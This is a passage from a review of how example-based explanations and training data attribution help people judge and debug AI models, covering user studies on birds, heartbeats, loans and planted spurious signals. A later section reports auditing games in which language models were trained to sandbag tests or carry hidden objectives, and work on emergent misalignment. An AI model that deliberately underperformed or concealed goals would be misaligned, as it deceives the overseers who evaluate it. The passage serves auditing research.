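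Examples can also mislead people when they don't fit the model's output. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people with varying knowledge of birds to name species, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and an explanation. The explanation was either text or a set of example images, and some explanations were deliberately incorrect. An incorrect explanation could accompany a correct suggestion. The researchers measured the difference in how well people relied on the AI with incorrect and with correct explanations, and called it "deception of reliance".

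*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. This seems to conflict with Casolin and colleagues' account of the same experiment, in which experts were more easily misled. But that account concerns examples that matched a wrong suggestion. When the examples don't match the suggestion, non-experts may do worse because they can't tell which of the two is wrong.

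Incorrect explanations may also harm people's performance after the explanations are gone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a follow-up by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles. After working with incorrect explanations, they also did worse when classifying on their own. The explanations were written text, so it is uncertain whether misleading examples would have the same lasting effect.

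### Adding the rival classes

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues show the same number of pictures but choose them differently. Their display, probable-class nearest neighbors (PCNN), shows the nearest training photograph from each of the classifier's five most probable classes. The Caspian tern then appears next to birds from the other four classes.

The researchers tested this on 60 people without special knowledge of birds. Each person saw 30 photographs, drawn from a pool of 300 correctly labeled and 300 wrongly labeled ones, and said whether the classifier's label was right. 33 people saw five neighbors from the predicted class, and the other 27 saw PCNN. Figures in the table are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

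| Display | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbors from the predicted class | 91.0 | 77.7 | 13.3 |
| One neighbor from each of five classes | 79.8 | 50.7 | 29.1 |

PCNN made people accept fewer labels, right or wrong, but their acceptance of wrong labels fell much more. They became better at telling the two apart, and average accuracy rose from 54.6 to 64.6 percent. In Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, examples did not improve people's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones.

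That improvement depends on half the labels being wrong. The classifier is right on 88.6 percent of the test photographs, so it would mislabel about 114 out of 1,000. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, PCNN would help them catch 31 more of these errors, but they would also reject 99 more correct labels. Their overall accuracy would fall from about 83 to 76 percent, and someone who accepted every label would be more accurate than both groups.

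PCNN would therefore be worth using with this classifier only if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct output. That is plausible where rejecting an output just means sending the case to a second person. The experiment had no group without examples, so it can't show whether showing neighbors from the predicted class is worse than showing no examples.

The neighbors also contained information that people may not have been able to use. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species. They used it to compare each test photograph with its nearest neighbor from each of the ten most probable classes, then multiplied its scores by the classifier's confidence scores. This raised accuracy from 85.8 to 88.6 percent for their best bird classifier and from 60.2 to 71.1 percent for the weakest.

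The wrong labels in the human study were those that remained after this correction. They were probably harder to spot than typical mistakes, so PCNN might help people more with an ordinary classifier.

Another study of examples from rival classes had a less favorable result, but it measured users' opinions. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a program tries to recognize it. When the program failed, some users saw other people's drawings of the same thing (normative examples), and others saw similar drawings of different things (comparative examples).

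Users who saw normative examples felt that they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the program's limitations and surprised users. Overseers look at examples to find such limitations, so a lower opinion of the program may be the right response. The users already knew that the program had failed, so the study does not show which kind of example would help someone discover a failure.

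### Typical examples instead of close ones

A designer can also choose clear examples of the predicted class instead of those closest to the input. If the model has mistaken one symbol for another, the closest examples may be the sloppiest versions of the wrong symbol, since those look most like the input. Clear versions would make the difference easier to see.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Their method first builds a prototype for each class by taking the median value of every pixel across the class's training images. It then uses feature scores to find the regions of the image that matter most to the class, and ranks the training images by

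L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where N is a training image, P is the prototype and Mᵢ is a mask that keeps only the pixels in region i. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. An image scores low if it looks like the prototype in the regions that matter, and the display shows the three images with the lowest scores.

This formula doesn't include the input. The input determines which class the examples come from, but the examples aren't chosen for their similarity to it, so these "neighbors" are more like prototypes. In a check on 100 test images, their average distance was 6.87 from the input and 4.14 from the prototype, compared with 4.92 and 5.55 for ordinary neighbors.

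Ford and Keane recruited 98 people online and showed them 36 digits, half of them misclassified. One group saw ordinary neighbors from the predicted class, and the other saw typical examples. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how correct each classification was. Wrong classifications received an average rating of 2.83 with ordinary neighbors and 2.49 with typical examples. Ratings for correct classifications were almost identical, at 4.35 and 4.33.

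People who saw typical examples also judged more of the outputs correctly (70 percent versus 65 percent) and spent less time on each one (12.9 seconds versus 15.7). They did not find the examples more helpful or trust the system more.

Unlike PCNN, typical examples made people doubt the wrong outputs without making them doubt the right ones. This may be because a correctly classified digit usually looks typical of its class, especially in this data set, where the images are clean and centered. A correctly classified bird may be a female or a juvenile that looks little like the typical photograph of its species. Ford and Keane also tested only six digits that the model often confused, and they warn that the method may work less well on natural images.

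These methods need a fixed list of classes to draw examples from. A language model's answer doesn't come from such a list, so a designer would first have to generate plausible rival answers and then find cases that support each one.

### Heartbeats that physicians can compare and edit

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studies people who know the task well. The model sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, into one normal and three abnormal classes. The display finds the 50 nearest neighbors regardless of class and outputs the majority class. It shows how many neighbors belong to each class, lists the neighbors in order of similarity, and overlays their traces, so that similar traces look almost like one line and dissimilar ones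 form a tangle.

Eleven physicians and three medical students thought aloud as they judged 12 heartbeats with each of three displays. One display showed the predicted class and its probability, with LIME highlighting. Another showed the neighbors, and the third showed the neighbors with an editor. The model was wrong on four of the 12 heartbeats in each set.

| Display | Agreed when the model was right (percent) | Agreed when it was wrong (percent) |
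|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 64 | 73 |
| Neighbors | 70 | 48 |
| Neighbors and editor | 67 | 50 |

With feature scores, participants agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven of the 14 first leaned toward the correct class and then found reasons for the model's wrong answer. One started to say that a heartbeat was not normal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then pointed to features that supported that classification.

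Participants could use the neighbors to question the model's prediction. For one heartbeat, most neighbors were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump that the heartbeat being classified lacked. The neighbors from one of the abnormal classes also lacked it, and the participant correctly chose that class. A display limited to the predicted class would have left out those abnormal neighbors.

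Each person saw only four model errors with each display, so the difference between feature scores and neighbors is about one error per person. Participants often responded to a wrong output by asking for more information about the patient instead of rejecting it. That might be the best response in a hospital, but it wouldn't be recorded in an experiment that only lets people answer "right" or "wrong".

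Showing all classes doesn't help much if one class has few examples. The model was 98.3 percent accurate overall but only about 70 percent accurate on two rare classes, one of which made up 0.8 percent of the training data. The neighbors of heartbeats in a rare class were sometimes a poor match. This confused participants, who didn't realize that the training data might contain too few similar heartbeats until the researchers explained it.

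The editor let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a heartbeat and see how its neighbors changed. Participants could therefore do counterfactual simulation, predicting the effect of a change and checking it immediately. One physician suspected that the model had called a heartbeat abnormal because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would add normal heartbeats to its neighbors. It did, and the physician became more confident in the output.

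Ten participants tested ideas in this way, but the editor did not further reduce participants' agreement with wrong outputs. The editor was always the last display shown, which may have hidden a benefit. Some participants couldn't make sense of an unexpected change, and the medical students often said they didn't know enough to choose a useful edit.

Intervening can make people doubt a correct output. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024) describes a bird classifier that lets users choose which parts of a photograph it should attend to. In one case, the classifier correctly identified a rufous hummingbird, but the user's choices changed the label to another hummingbird, which made people more likely to reject the original answer. In another, the label for a chipping sparrow changed repeatedly,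 and all four species the classifier suggested were wrong. Overseers have reason to be cautious when an output changes easily, but they can't infer the right answer from that alone.

### Teaching cases before the work starts

All of these displays make each case more work to judge. An alternative is to use a small set of well-chosen cases to teach overseers, before they start, where the model fails.

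Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, begin with a simple model of what a person learns from such cases. The person first decides whether to use the AI's answer, and works out her own answer only if she decides not to. Teaching affects the first decision but not her skill at the task. Each taught case xᵢ leaves her with a lesson, either "use the AI" or "decide yourself", and a threshold γᵢ for how similar a new case must be before the lesson applies. Given a new case x, she

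- recalls every taught case whose similarity to x, written K(x, xᵢ), is greater than γᵢ;
- adds up the similarities for each of the two lessons and follows the lesson with the larger total;
- falls back on her existing habits if no taught case is similar enough.

Suppose a loan officer has learned from one case to decide for herself when an applicant has been shopping around for a car loan, and from another to use the model when an applicant has a short credit history. A new applicant, Robert, has a similarity of 0.8 to the first case and 0.6 to the second, and both values exceed the thresholds for those cases. Because he is more similar to the first case, the officer decides for herself.

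The designer can also use the model to choose the teaching cases. This requires a collection of cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the person and the AI get each one wrong. Starting with no lessons, a greedy algorithm tries every combination of case and threshold, keeps the one that would most reduce the simulated person's mistakes across the collection, and repeats the search for the next case. The designer can require that all cases within a lesson's reach call for the same action, so that the lesson is never wrong within the collection.

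Under that requirement, Mozannar and colleagues prove that

mistakes after greedy teaching ≤ (1 − 1/e) × mistakes after the best possible teaching + (1/e) × mistakes without teaching

where 1/e is about 0.37. If an untaught person would make 300 mistakes and the best set of cases would reduce that to 100, the greedy set leaves at most 174.

The guarantee applies only to people who learn as the model assumes, and the designer also has to know where the person tends to make mistakes. In one simulation, simulated people taught with 30 cases fell 6.4 percentage points short of perfect decisions about when to use the AI if the algorithm had their error rates, and 13.5 points short if it didn't. With no teaching, they fell 16.7 points short.

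Mozannar and colleagues tested the method by asking 150 crowd workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They used a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on the others, so they knew which lessons people should learn.

One group of 50 people worked through nine cases chosen by the algorithm. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two more cases that marked the edge of the region, and the words most typical of the region. They then wrote down a lesson, which they could consult during the test. A second group studied cases chosen with LIME, without the extra cases at the edge. A third group received no teaching.

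In the first group, 25 of 50 people wrote lessons that correctly identified where the AI was good or bad, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Of the 25 in the first group who failed, 14 described the type of question or defined the region too broadly or too narrowly, for example by writing "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

On the 15 test questions, the taught group did no better overall than the untaught group. The two groups scored 58.2 and 57.6 on a 100-point measure of how well the words in an answer match the correct one. The taught group had learned when to trust themselves better than they had learned when to trust the AI. They scored higher than the untaught group when they chose to answer for themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6), but lower when they used the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8).

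The comparison somewhat favored the untaught group, because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Within the taught group, people with correct lessons scored 62.8 and the others scored 53.5. The correct lessons may have raised scores, but people who write better lessons may also be more careful readers. Even people with correct lessons often failed to follow them.

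### Written rules

If half of the learners draw the wrong lesson from the cases, the teacher could state the lesson. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds groups of cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and has a language model describe each group. The method then searches for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and asks for a better description. For example, the first description of a set of photographs of empty highways at night didn't mention that there were no cars. The language model revised it after the method found a photograph of a busy city street that resembled the description.

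During training, people answer a case from the region, learn whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule and browse other cases from the region. They still see examples, but they no longer have to work out what the examples have in common.

In the first of two tasks used to test this, about 50 people per condition looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car.

| Condition | Accuracy (percent) |
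|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 |
| People alone | 78.5 |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2 |
| Practice and feedback, no written rules | 80.4 |
| Training with written rules | 82.6 |
| Recommendations during the task, no training | 81.4 |
| Training with written rules, and recommendations during the task | 79.9 |

Only people trained with written rules and given no recommendations during the task did significantly better than people who worked with the AI without training (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Mozannar, Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit came from more than familiarity with the task. But the group that practiced without written rules scored only 2.2 points lower, little more than one standard error, and it practiced on regions found by a different method. The experiment therefore supports training, but it doesn't show that the written rules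 caused the improvement.

In the second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. They scored 75.0 percent without training and 74.4 percent with it. Untrained people who were shown recommendations during the task scored lower, at 69.8 percent, though the difference was not significant after correction. People working without the AI scored only 52.8 percent, so following it was usually the right choice. GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people may have learned from them much of what the training would have taught.

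Newer models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 on such questions, so people have fewer errors to learn from and might have even less reason to question an answer. Training overseers could still be useful on harder tasks if a model's remaining errors fall into regions that people can recognize.

### Practice that teaches only that the AI makes mistakes

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more general kind of training with 234 participants. They had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and an AI gave them advice, with highlighted words as the explanation. Participants judged ten reviews, then eight more, then another ten. For three of the four groups, the middle eight were practice at debugging the AI. These participants corrected the highlighting, said whether the advice was right, and received feedback. The fourth group judged the eight reviews as usual.

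The practice did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each round, but across all groups people estimated 5.8 both before and after the middle part. In the three practice groups, people's own accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent. They accepted less of the correct advice (RAIR fell from 38 to 30 percent) and did not become better at resisting the wrong advice (RSR fell from 64 to 61 percent).

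Practice may not have caused the decline. He and colleagues found no significant difference across the four groups in how much reliance changed, so people may just have been tired by the last round. The result shows more clearly that practice didn't help than that it did harm.

The practice was unlikely to succeed, partly because the AI was right on only half of the practice reviews. The researchers had chosen this rate to encourage critical thinking and avoid revealing the AI's true accuracy. As a result, people who already underestimated the AI saw it do worse than it would in the real task. He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression made people rely on the AI too little, although the order in which people saw its successes and failures had no significant effect.

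The practice also highlighted words instead of showing similar cases, and its reviews did not represent the kinds of cases where the AI was especially good or bad. In terms of Mozannar and colleagues' model, people received lessons without learning which new cases the lessons applied to. A loan officer who learns that the model is sometimes wrong can only become more suspicious of every refusal, but if she learns that it is often wrong about people shopping for car loans, she knows to look again at Robert's application.

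## Finding faults that nobody suspected

The teaching methods just described need cases where someone has already recorded the model's mistakes, so they can't help with a fault that those cases don't reveal. Relying on a spurious signal is often such a fault, because it makes the model look more accurate when the test cases contain the signal too.

Overturning one wrong output doesn't reveal a systematic fault either, such as the branch software that logs the bank's own checks as credit inquiries.

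Whether an officer finds such a fault depends partly on what she already suspects, because an explanation that helps her confirm a suspicion may not help her form one. If she has heard about the software, she can pull a dozen files from the branch and check. If she hasn't, a single refused file gives her no reason to compare branches rather than ages, addresses or loan sizes.

### Planting a fault on purpose

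Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both situations. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and to tell ten dog breeds apart. Before training, they altered the images of one class by pasting on a small hospital tag, adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, the altered class was children who had not reached puberty, so a network could learn that a tag means "pre-puberty", although the tag has no medical meaning.

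Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so Adebayo and colleagues measured this with a spurious score. For a signal that accompanied class j in training,

spurious score = P(output is j once the signal is added, given that the output was not j before)

A network's score for the tag is the fraction of untagged X-rays it assigns to other age groups that it classifies as pre-puberty once the tag is added. If 90 out of 100 switch, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

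A bank could run the same test by adding a recent credit inquiry to the files of accepted applicants and counting how many the model then rejects. But someone has to suspect that credit inquiries matter before the score can confirm it or rule it out.

### Explanations with and without a suspicion

With both kinds of network available, Adebayo and colleagues could ask what an explanation would reveal to someone who knew about the signal and to someone who didn't. They used three measures, each of which compares two sets of explanations. For the tag, the comparisons are:

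| Measure | What it compares | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The faulty network's explanations of tagged images, and an ideal explanation that marks only the tag | The method can confirm a suspected fault |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal networks' explanations of untagged images | Nothing would alert someone who doesn't know about the tag |
| False alarm | The faulty and normal networks' explanations of tagged images | The method may accuse a sound network |

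Heatmaps did fairly well when the signal was known and visible. On hand X-rays, maps from four methods had similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 to the ideal explanation of the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21 when the signal was a blurred background. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it, and a normal network's maps of tagged images still had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal explanation.

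Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates with images. The scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but did not reveal reliance on the blur. When the researchers tested only concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist, they could not tell the faulty network from the normal one.

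The example-based method ranked training images by their estimated influence on an output. For images that contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it when the network was faulty than when it was not. For images without the signal, the test detected no difference between the two networks.

That test measured the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the image being explained, which is close to Hanawa and colleagues' minimum requirement for a sensible explanation. The share rose when the network relied on the planted signal, because tagged X-rays bring up other tagged X-rays, which all come from one class. A designer who used the share to judge explanations would see this as consistency and feel more confident about the faulty network.

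### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants saw heatmaps, concept scores, ranked training examples or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

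| Display | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw ranked training examples gave a median rating of 3 whether the model was faulty or normal, and whether or not they had been warned. Among people who received no warning, those who saw ranked examples rated both models one point lower than those who saw only predictions. The examples seem to have made people more doubtful in general, without helping them tell the two models apart.

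People who saw heatmaps or concept scores may have noticed something even without a warning, since their median rating was a point lower for the faulty model than for the normal one. But that lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned people to reject the faulty models. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected them.

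Willingness to recommend a model is an imperfect measure of whether someone has found its fault. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that pilot participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may also have noticed the signal and not minded it. Medians on a five-point scale can also hide a minority who did find the fault.

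### Four things that have to go right

The case for using training examples to find an unsuspected fault rests on four premises:

1. The fault left a trace in the training data.
2. The method retrieves training cases that carry the trace.
3. The overseer asks about an output that the fault affected.
4. She recognizes what the retrieved cases have in common, and that it should not matter.

The trace was present in this experiment because the researchers had put it there. Retrieval also worked, at least when the image being explained contained the signal. The difficulty for an engineer who suspects nothing is choosing which output to explain. As Adebayo and colleagues describe it, she would have to pick a tagged X-ray and then notice that the top-ranked training images also have tags. Unless she already knows about the tag, she would pick such an X-ray only by luck.

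Suppose one X-ray in 50 has a tag and she inspects 20 at random. The chance that none of them has a tag is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. She could improve her chance of finding one by inspecting only the network's errors, but that requires ground-truth labels. It would also miss every tagged X-ray of a pre-pubescent child, since the tag leads the network to the correct answer in those cases.

Choosing the wrong output can't be the whole explanation, though. People who had received the warning knew what to look for, but their median rating of the faulty model with ranked examples was still 3. They may have missed the signal in the retrieved images, which is likely with a blurred background, or seen it and not thought it serious enough. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

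### Recognizing what the cases share

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating recognition. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted words in movie reviews so that a classifier would learn to treat those words as signs of a positive or negative review. They inserted six neutral adjectives into positive reviews in one version, and used common first names or male and female pronouns in the others.

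Nine graduate students with experience of similar models then tried to find the planted words. For each type of explanation, a student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could test ideas by typing in new text. The students knew that the fault involved particular words, but not which ones. The researchers had chosen these reviews, so the students did not have to come across relevant errors by chance.

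| Explanation | Planted words identified (percent) | Average number of tests on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6 | 22.1 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0 | 28.6 |

Students who saw only the influential reviews identified almost nothing, and most gave up early. A movie review has hundreds of words, and the display didn't show which ones made it influential. Students did far better when those words were highlighted. The sample is tiny, and the researchers invented the combined display themselves, but the gap between 3.7 and 47.0 percent is large. It suggests that training examples can contain evidence of a fault without people being able to see it.

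Reading whole examples can reveal faults that don't lie in any single word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at the influential examples behind a model's mistakes on yes-or-no questions about a passage. They noticed that the examples often had the same form as the question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" They then changed "the same as" to "different from" in test questions of this form. This should have reversed every answer, but only 23 percent of the model's answers changed. Nobody had reported this fault before, but the people who found it were researchers who knew the method well and tested their hunch.

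The fault may also be easier to see in a plain sample of the model's outputs. Sixt and colleagues created images of two kinds of abstract animal, made of blocks, that differed in the position of their legs. They made color a clue to the right answer when the legs were ambiguous, and the model learned to use it. One group of participants saw a grid of 50 images, sorted by how confidently the model assigned them to each kind. Other groups saw either images gradually altered to change the model's output or sets of images with highlighted regions that represented concepts the model had learned.

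Participants then judged whether each of five attributes mattered to the model. The analysis kept 192 of the 240 participants. They were right 80.8 percent of the time with the plain grid, 84.5 percent with the altered images and 32.2 percent with the concepts. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The difference between the grid and the altered images was not significant overall, but for color, 59.2 percent were right with the grid and 82.3 percent with the altered images. The altered images also led more people to say that the background mattered, though the model largely ignored it.

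People's written answers show one reason they missed the color bias. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, so they ruled out color when they saw both animals in both colors. Most people who reasoned this way failed to find the bias. A loan officer could make the same mistake if she saw that the model had accepted one customer with a recent inquiry and concluded that inquiries don't matter.

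The questionnaire also named color as a possibility. This makes the task easier than finding an unsuspected fault, where the overseer has to think of the attribute herself.

### Faults in language models

People often discover a fault by noticing odd outputs. Sixt and colleagues mention Twitter's image-cropping program, which users found favored white people over people of color. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful fault in a language model. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent.

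Some months later, a second analysis found a cause. Responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs that mentioned them in 76.2 percent of the data sets.

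A search of the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 then turned up many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. People had found the fault by reading outputs. Once they had a word to search for, examining the training process helped them explain it and find related faults.

The four premises are also harder to satisfy for a language model. Training examples may bring out a fault without containing anything that a reader would connect with it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a model on coding problems alone, and it still developed habits such as presenting both sides of an issue. They suspect that the model picked up these habits earlier and that fine-tuning brought them out. An auditor would therefore find nothing by searching the coding problems for even-handed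 essays.

Retrieved documents may also share a theme with the fault without having caused it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example. The researchers retrieved web documents that strongly activated internal features linked to this behavior, then turned them into prompt-response pairs that kept the original content and tone. Fine-tuning models on these pairs did not reproduce the behavior, although training on synthetic pairs derived from the same documents did. Such documents might still help an auditor decide what to test, but it would be a mistake to report them as the cause.

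Someone who only guesses at a fault may search in the wrong direction. In Nautiyal's experiment with a planted word, searching for the behavior required a sample of it. The word's tokens gave a consistent signal only when that sample came from responses in which the model had used the word. When Nautiyal instead placed the word at the start of an artificial reply, the match was close to zero in two runs and pointed the opposite way in the third.

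One solution is to let a program choose the outputs. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares a model's responses to ordinary prompts before and after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The method represents each change in response as a direction in the model's internal representation, and does the same for the difference between the two responses in each training pair. It then groups prompts and training pairs whose directions are similar.

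One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to fulfill, along with training pairs in which the preferred response also complied. An overseer could read such a group without knowing beforehand what to look for. But a second group contained harmful requests that the model had also begun to fulfill, along with training pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal, so the training examples in a group don't always explain the change. Goodfire does not claim that grouping alone would have found the narrower form of the fault, which its researchers already knew about. The study did not test whether people could use the groups to find faults.

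### What auditors learned

Researchers practice finding unknown faults in auditing games, where one team prepares a model and another investigates it without knowing what the first team did. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) inspired a later game by the UK AI Security Institute and others, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which added harmless models. Without harmless models, researchers can learn whether auditors find faults, but not how often they would report faults in sound models.

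The auditors, a team of three or four people, received five models and had to identify which ones performed below their real ability on tests. They knew what kind of fault to look for, but not how the models were trained. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly, missed one faulty model, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models themselves, they classified two of the five correctly.

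Much of the trouble came from relying on transcripts and on varying the prompts. The harmless models had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and their results often looked suspicious. In an easier trial game, reading outputs had mostly worked. The two games involved only one team and ten models, so the success rates are weak evidence about auditors in general. But the false accusations illustrate how a person looking for a fault can mistake almost anything unusual for evidence of one, which could also happen with training examples.

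*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. The auditor, an AI agent based on the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could list ten guesses at the model's hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue. These results may not carry over to people or to stronger agents.

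Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes called a tool too rarely, could not separate useful results from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. The students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study had a similar difficulty with influential reviews.

One of the tools gave the agent summaries of 50 conversations as examples of the model's behavior. Another program had rated these conversations as especially concerning or bizarre. Overall, the agent did slightly worse with the summaries, at 30.9 percent. It recognized models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it recognized models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. The program had started from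 a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of them about sabotage. Examples chosen because they seem worrying can steer an auditor toward the faults that the selector had in mind and away from others.

Neither Taylor and colleagues' auditors nor the AI agent could search the training data, so these results don't show how much searching it would help. Measuring that would require teams that differ only in their access to the data. If one team had access to the data and the model's internal workings while another had only a chat window, the first team's success could come from either advantage. The game would also need to include harmless models, because any large training set contains strange documents that an auditor could mistake for the source of a fault.

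## Correcting a model by changing its training data

An officer who overrides the model's refusal of Robert's application changes the result only for Robert. The model will still refuse the next applicant whose "credit inquiries" were really the bank's own checks, unless someone fixes it, often by changing the training data and retraining it.

Her override records what she thought of the application, so it doesn't supply new training data by itself either. The bank gets a ground-truth label for Robert only if it lends him the money and sees whether he repays.

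### The repair loop

A repair that starts from one bad output goes through six steps:

1. Choose an output that is wrong.
2. Find training cases that may have contributed to it, using similarity or training data attribution.
3. Have a person judge whether anything is wrong with those cases.
4. Relabel, correct or remove cases, or add new ones.
5. Retrain the model.
6. Test it on new cases, to see whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has become worse.

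Suppose the bank's developers trace Robert's refusal to 40 past customers of the branch with the faulty software. The developers should correct the inquiry counts for all of the branch's customers. Relabeling the 40 would be a mistake because they did default, and removing them would leave the model with less data about the branch. Influence scores don't show that the counts need correcting, because they estimate only what would happen if a case were missing.

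The list of candidates may also be wrong, given how much attribution methods disagree. But the process ends with a test, so a bad list wastes time and computing power without necessarily misleading anyone.

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked practitioners what they would want from training data attribution. They first interviewed ten people who built or used machine learning systems in areas such as health care and human resources, none of whom had heard of the technique. People who only used the systems had little interest in the training data, while developers saw it as the main source of bugs and the main way to fix them.

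The researchers then gave 31 people with experience developing models a mock debugging tool, with one error by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. Participants chose whether the tool should judge the relevance of training cases by the effect of removing them (38 percent of choices), giving them more weight (39 percent), or changing their labels (23 percent). Extra weight stood in for collecting more data of the same kind. The differences were not significant, and participants often based their choice on what they guessed had caused the error. For example, someone who thought the training images lacked variety wanted more images.

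No participant asked to see just one training case, although the standard definition of influence concerns the removal of one case. 64 percent of choices were for ten cases, the most the tool allowed. Participants also wanted to know that fixing one error would not disrupt the rest of the model. The sample was small, and because the tool was a mock-up, the study shows what developers expect to find useful, which may differ from what would help them.

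### Correcting labels in pairs

A wrong label is easy to fix once someone has found it. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, present a method called CINCER for models that receive training cases one at a time, some of them mislabeled. It compares each new label with the model's own prediction:

margin = P(label the model predicts) − P(label the case arrived with)

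Suppose a record arrives marked "repaid", and the model gives "defaulted" a probability of 0.85 and "repaid" a probability of 0.15 (invented numbers). The margin between them is 0.70, above the 0.2 threshold used in the experiments, so CINCER sends the record to a person to check.

It also shows her an older training case, James, labeled "defaulted". It chose his case because removing it would do the most to make the model predict "repaid" for the new one. If James did default, the new label is probably wrong. If the new label is right, James's label may be wrong and may have been skewing the model's predictions since it entered the data. She can correct either label or both.

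CINCER chooses the older case with the influence function described earlier, but uses the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of curvature, in place of the Hessian. Teso and colleagues made this change because they found the Hessian unreliable for networks trained on noisy labels, and the Fisher matrix gives more stable results.

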